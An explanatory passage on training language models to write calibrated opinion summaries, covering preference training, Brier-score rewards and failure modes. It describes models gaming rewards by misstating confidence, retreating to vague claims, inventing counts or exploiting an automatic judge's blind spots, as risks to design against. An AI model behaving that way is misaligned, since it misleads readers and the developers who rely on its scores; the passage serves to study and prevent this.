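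Another option is to train on preferences. An editor takes a model's sentence, such as "Residents are furious", corrects it to "Seven of nine forum accounts object", and labels the correction as better. Training then makes the model more likely to write sentences like the correction than like the original. In some pairs, the stronger claim should be labeled as better, such as "nearly all" over "some" when 960 of 1,000 accounts object. The two sentences in each pair should also be similar in length, or the model may learn to write more.

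Nobody seems to have published a test of either kind of training for this purpose. *QQSUM* (Tang et al., 2025) comes closest, presenting a system that answers shoppers' questions by summarizing reviews and stating how common each opinion is. The system quantified opinions more accurately than other systems that retrieve reviews before answering.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also use a score that makes overconfidence costly. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with a probability that it is right. If the score for confidence is the Brier score, the reward is:

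reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated probability. Suppose the claim "most residents object" has a 47% chance of being true. A model that states 47% has an expected reward of 0.22, while one that states 95% has an expected reward of −0.01. Under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, both would have an expected reward of 0.47. Damani and colleagues reported that training with the reward that includes q improved calibration with no loss of accuracy.

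The choice of scoring rule matters, even among rules that reward honesty about confidence. The logarithmic score, another common rule, has no limit on its penalty for confident errors. If it replaced the Brier score here, a model that honestly reported 47% confidence would receive an average reward of −0.22. It could get zero instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest answer is never negative, so the model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

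Several later methods use the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model on a version of the Brier score that is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the Brier score to a reward for correct answers and also uses the confidence the model states while reasoning.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recent reward functions for confidence calibration aren't proper scoring rules, so a model may get a higher reward by misstating its confidence. One of them rewards a smaller absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without the smoothing, if a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% confidence gives an average gap of 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30.

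All these methods score a single answer, whereas a digest is prose. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a method better suited to digests. Band and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to write paragraphs that included statements of confidence, then rewarded paragraphs that helped a simulated reader give well-calibrated answers to related questions. For a digest, the question could be what share of the forum's accounts object.

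None of this work appears to have tested calibration training on opinion summaries. One obstacle is that the reward requires the true answer, and few local disputes have been polled. Product reviews could supply true answers about what reviewers think. Wayfair's released data cover 92,000 products with 100 to 300 reviews each, labelled by aspect and sentiment. A developer could show a model 20 random reviews of a chair, ask for the probability that most reviewers who mention assembly praise it, and score the answer against all the chair's reviews.

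That would teach a model how much a small random sample can support, but nothing about buyers who never write reviews. Because the labels come from a language model, the developer would also have to check a sample of them by hand.

### How these remedies can fail

A model trained to avoid overstatement may start to hedge everything. The reward above encourages this if the model can choose its own claims. When the model states its confidence honestly, a claim with probability p of being true scores p² on average. "Most residents object" scores 0.22, and "seven of the nine accounts object", at 99%, scores 0.98. The reward usefully favours narrower claims, but it also gives "some people have opinions about the bus lanes" the maximum score of 1. Developers can prevent the model from retreating to such vague claims by having software choose the claims, so that the model must give a probability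 for "most of the forum's accounts object". They should also include cases where a strong claim is right, and count how often the model writes "some" or "may" when 960 of 1,000 accounts object.

Models that learn to include counts may invent them. A model trained on thousands of sentences like "seven of nine accounts object" can write "12 of 15" when its input contains no numbers. Huang and colleagues asked models to supply counts, and their fairness measures don't check whether those counts were right. Software should compare each number in a summary with the record and reject any that isn't there. Developers can also remove the counts from the input and check that the summary contains none.

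A reward based on an automatic judge has a different weakness, because the model learns to exploit whatever the judge doesn't check. Malon suggested that a summarizer optimized for opinion prevalence could score higher with shorter summaries. But with that metric, a model could earn the same reward for "everyone loves the lid" as for "the lid is good". Developers should keep a second test out of training, preferably one in which people read the summary and estimate what share of reviewers hold each opinion. If the judge's scores rise while readers' estimates get no closer to the true shares, the model is learning to raise its score without informing readers any better.

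Efforts to protect minority opinions can also make them look more common than they are. Marozzo and colleagues print a summary of reviews of an electric toothbrush that calls the reviews "mixed" and spends about half its length on drawbacks, such as a slippery handle and slow charging. It refers to "many users" and "several reviewers" but gives no counts, so a shopper can't tell whether 5% or 50% of reviewers had trouble with charging. A developer can test for this problem by giving the system three sets of reviews, with 50%, 25% and 5% negative. If the system calls all three "mixed", it gives the smaller minorities too much weight.
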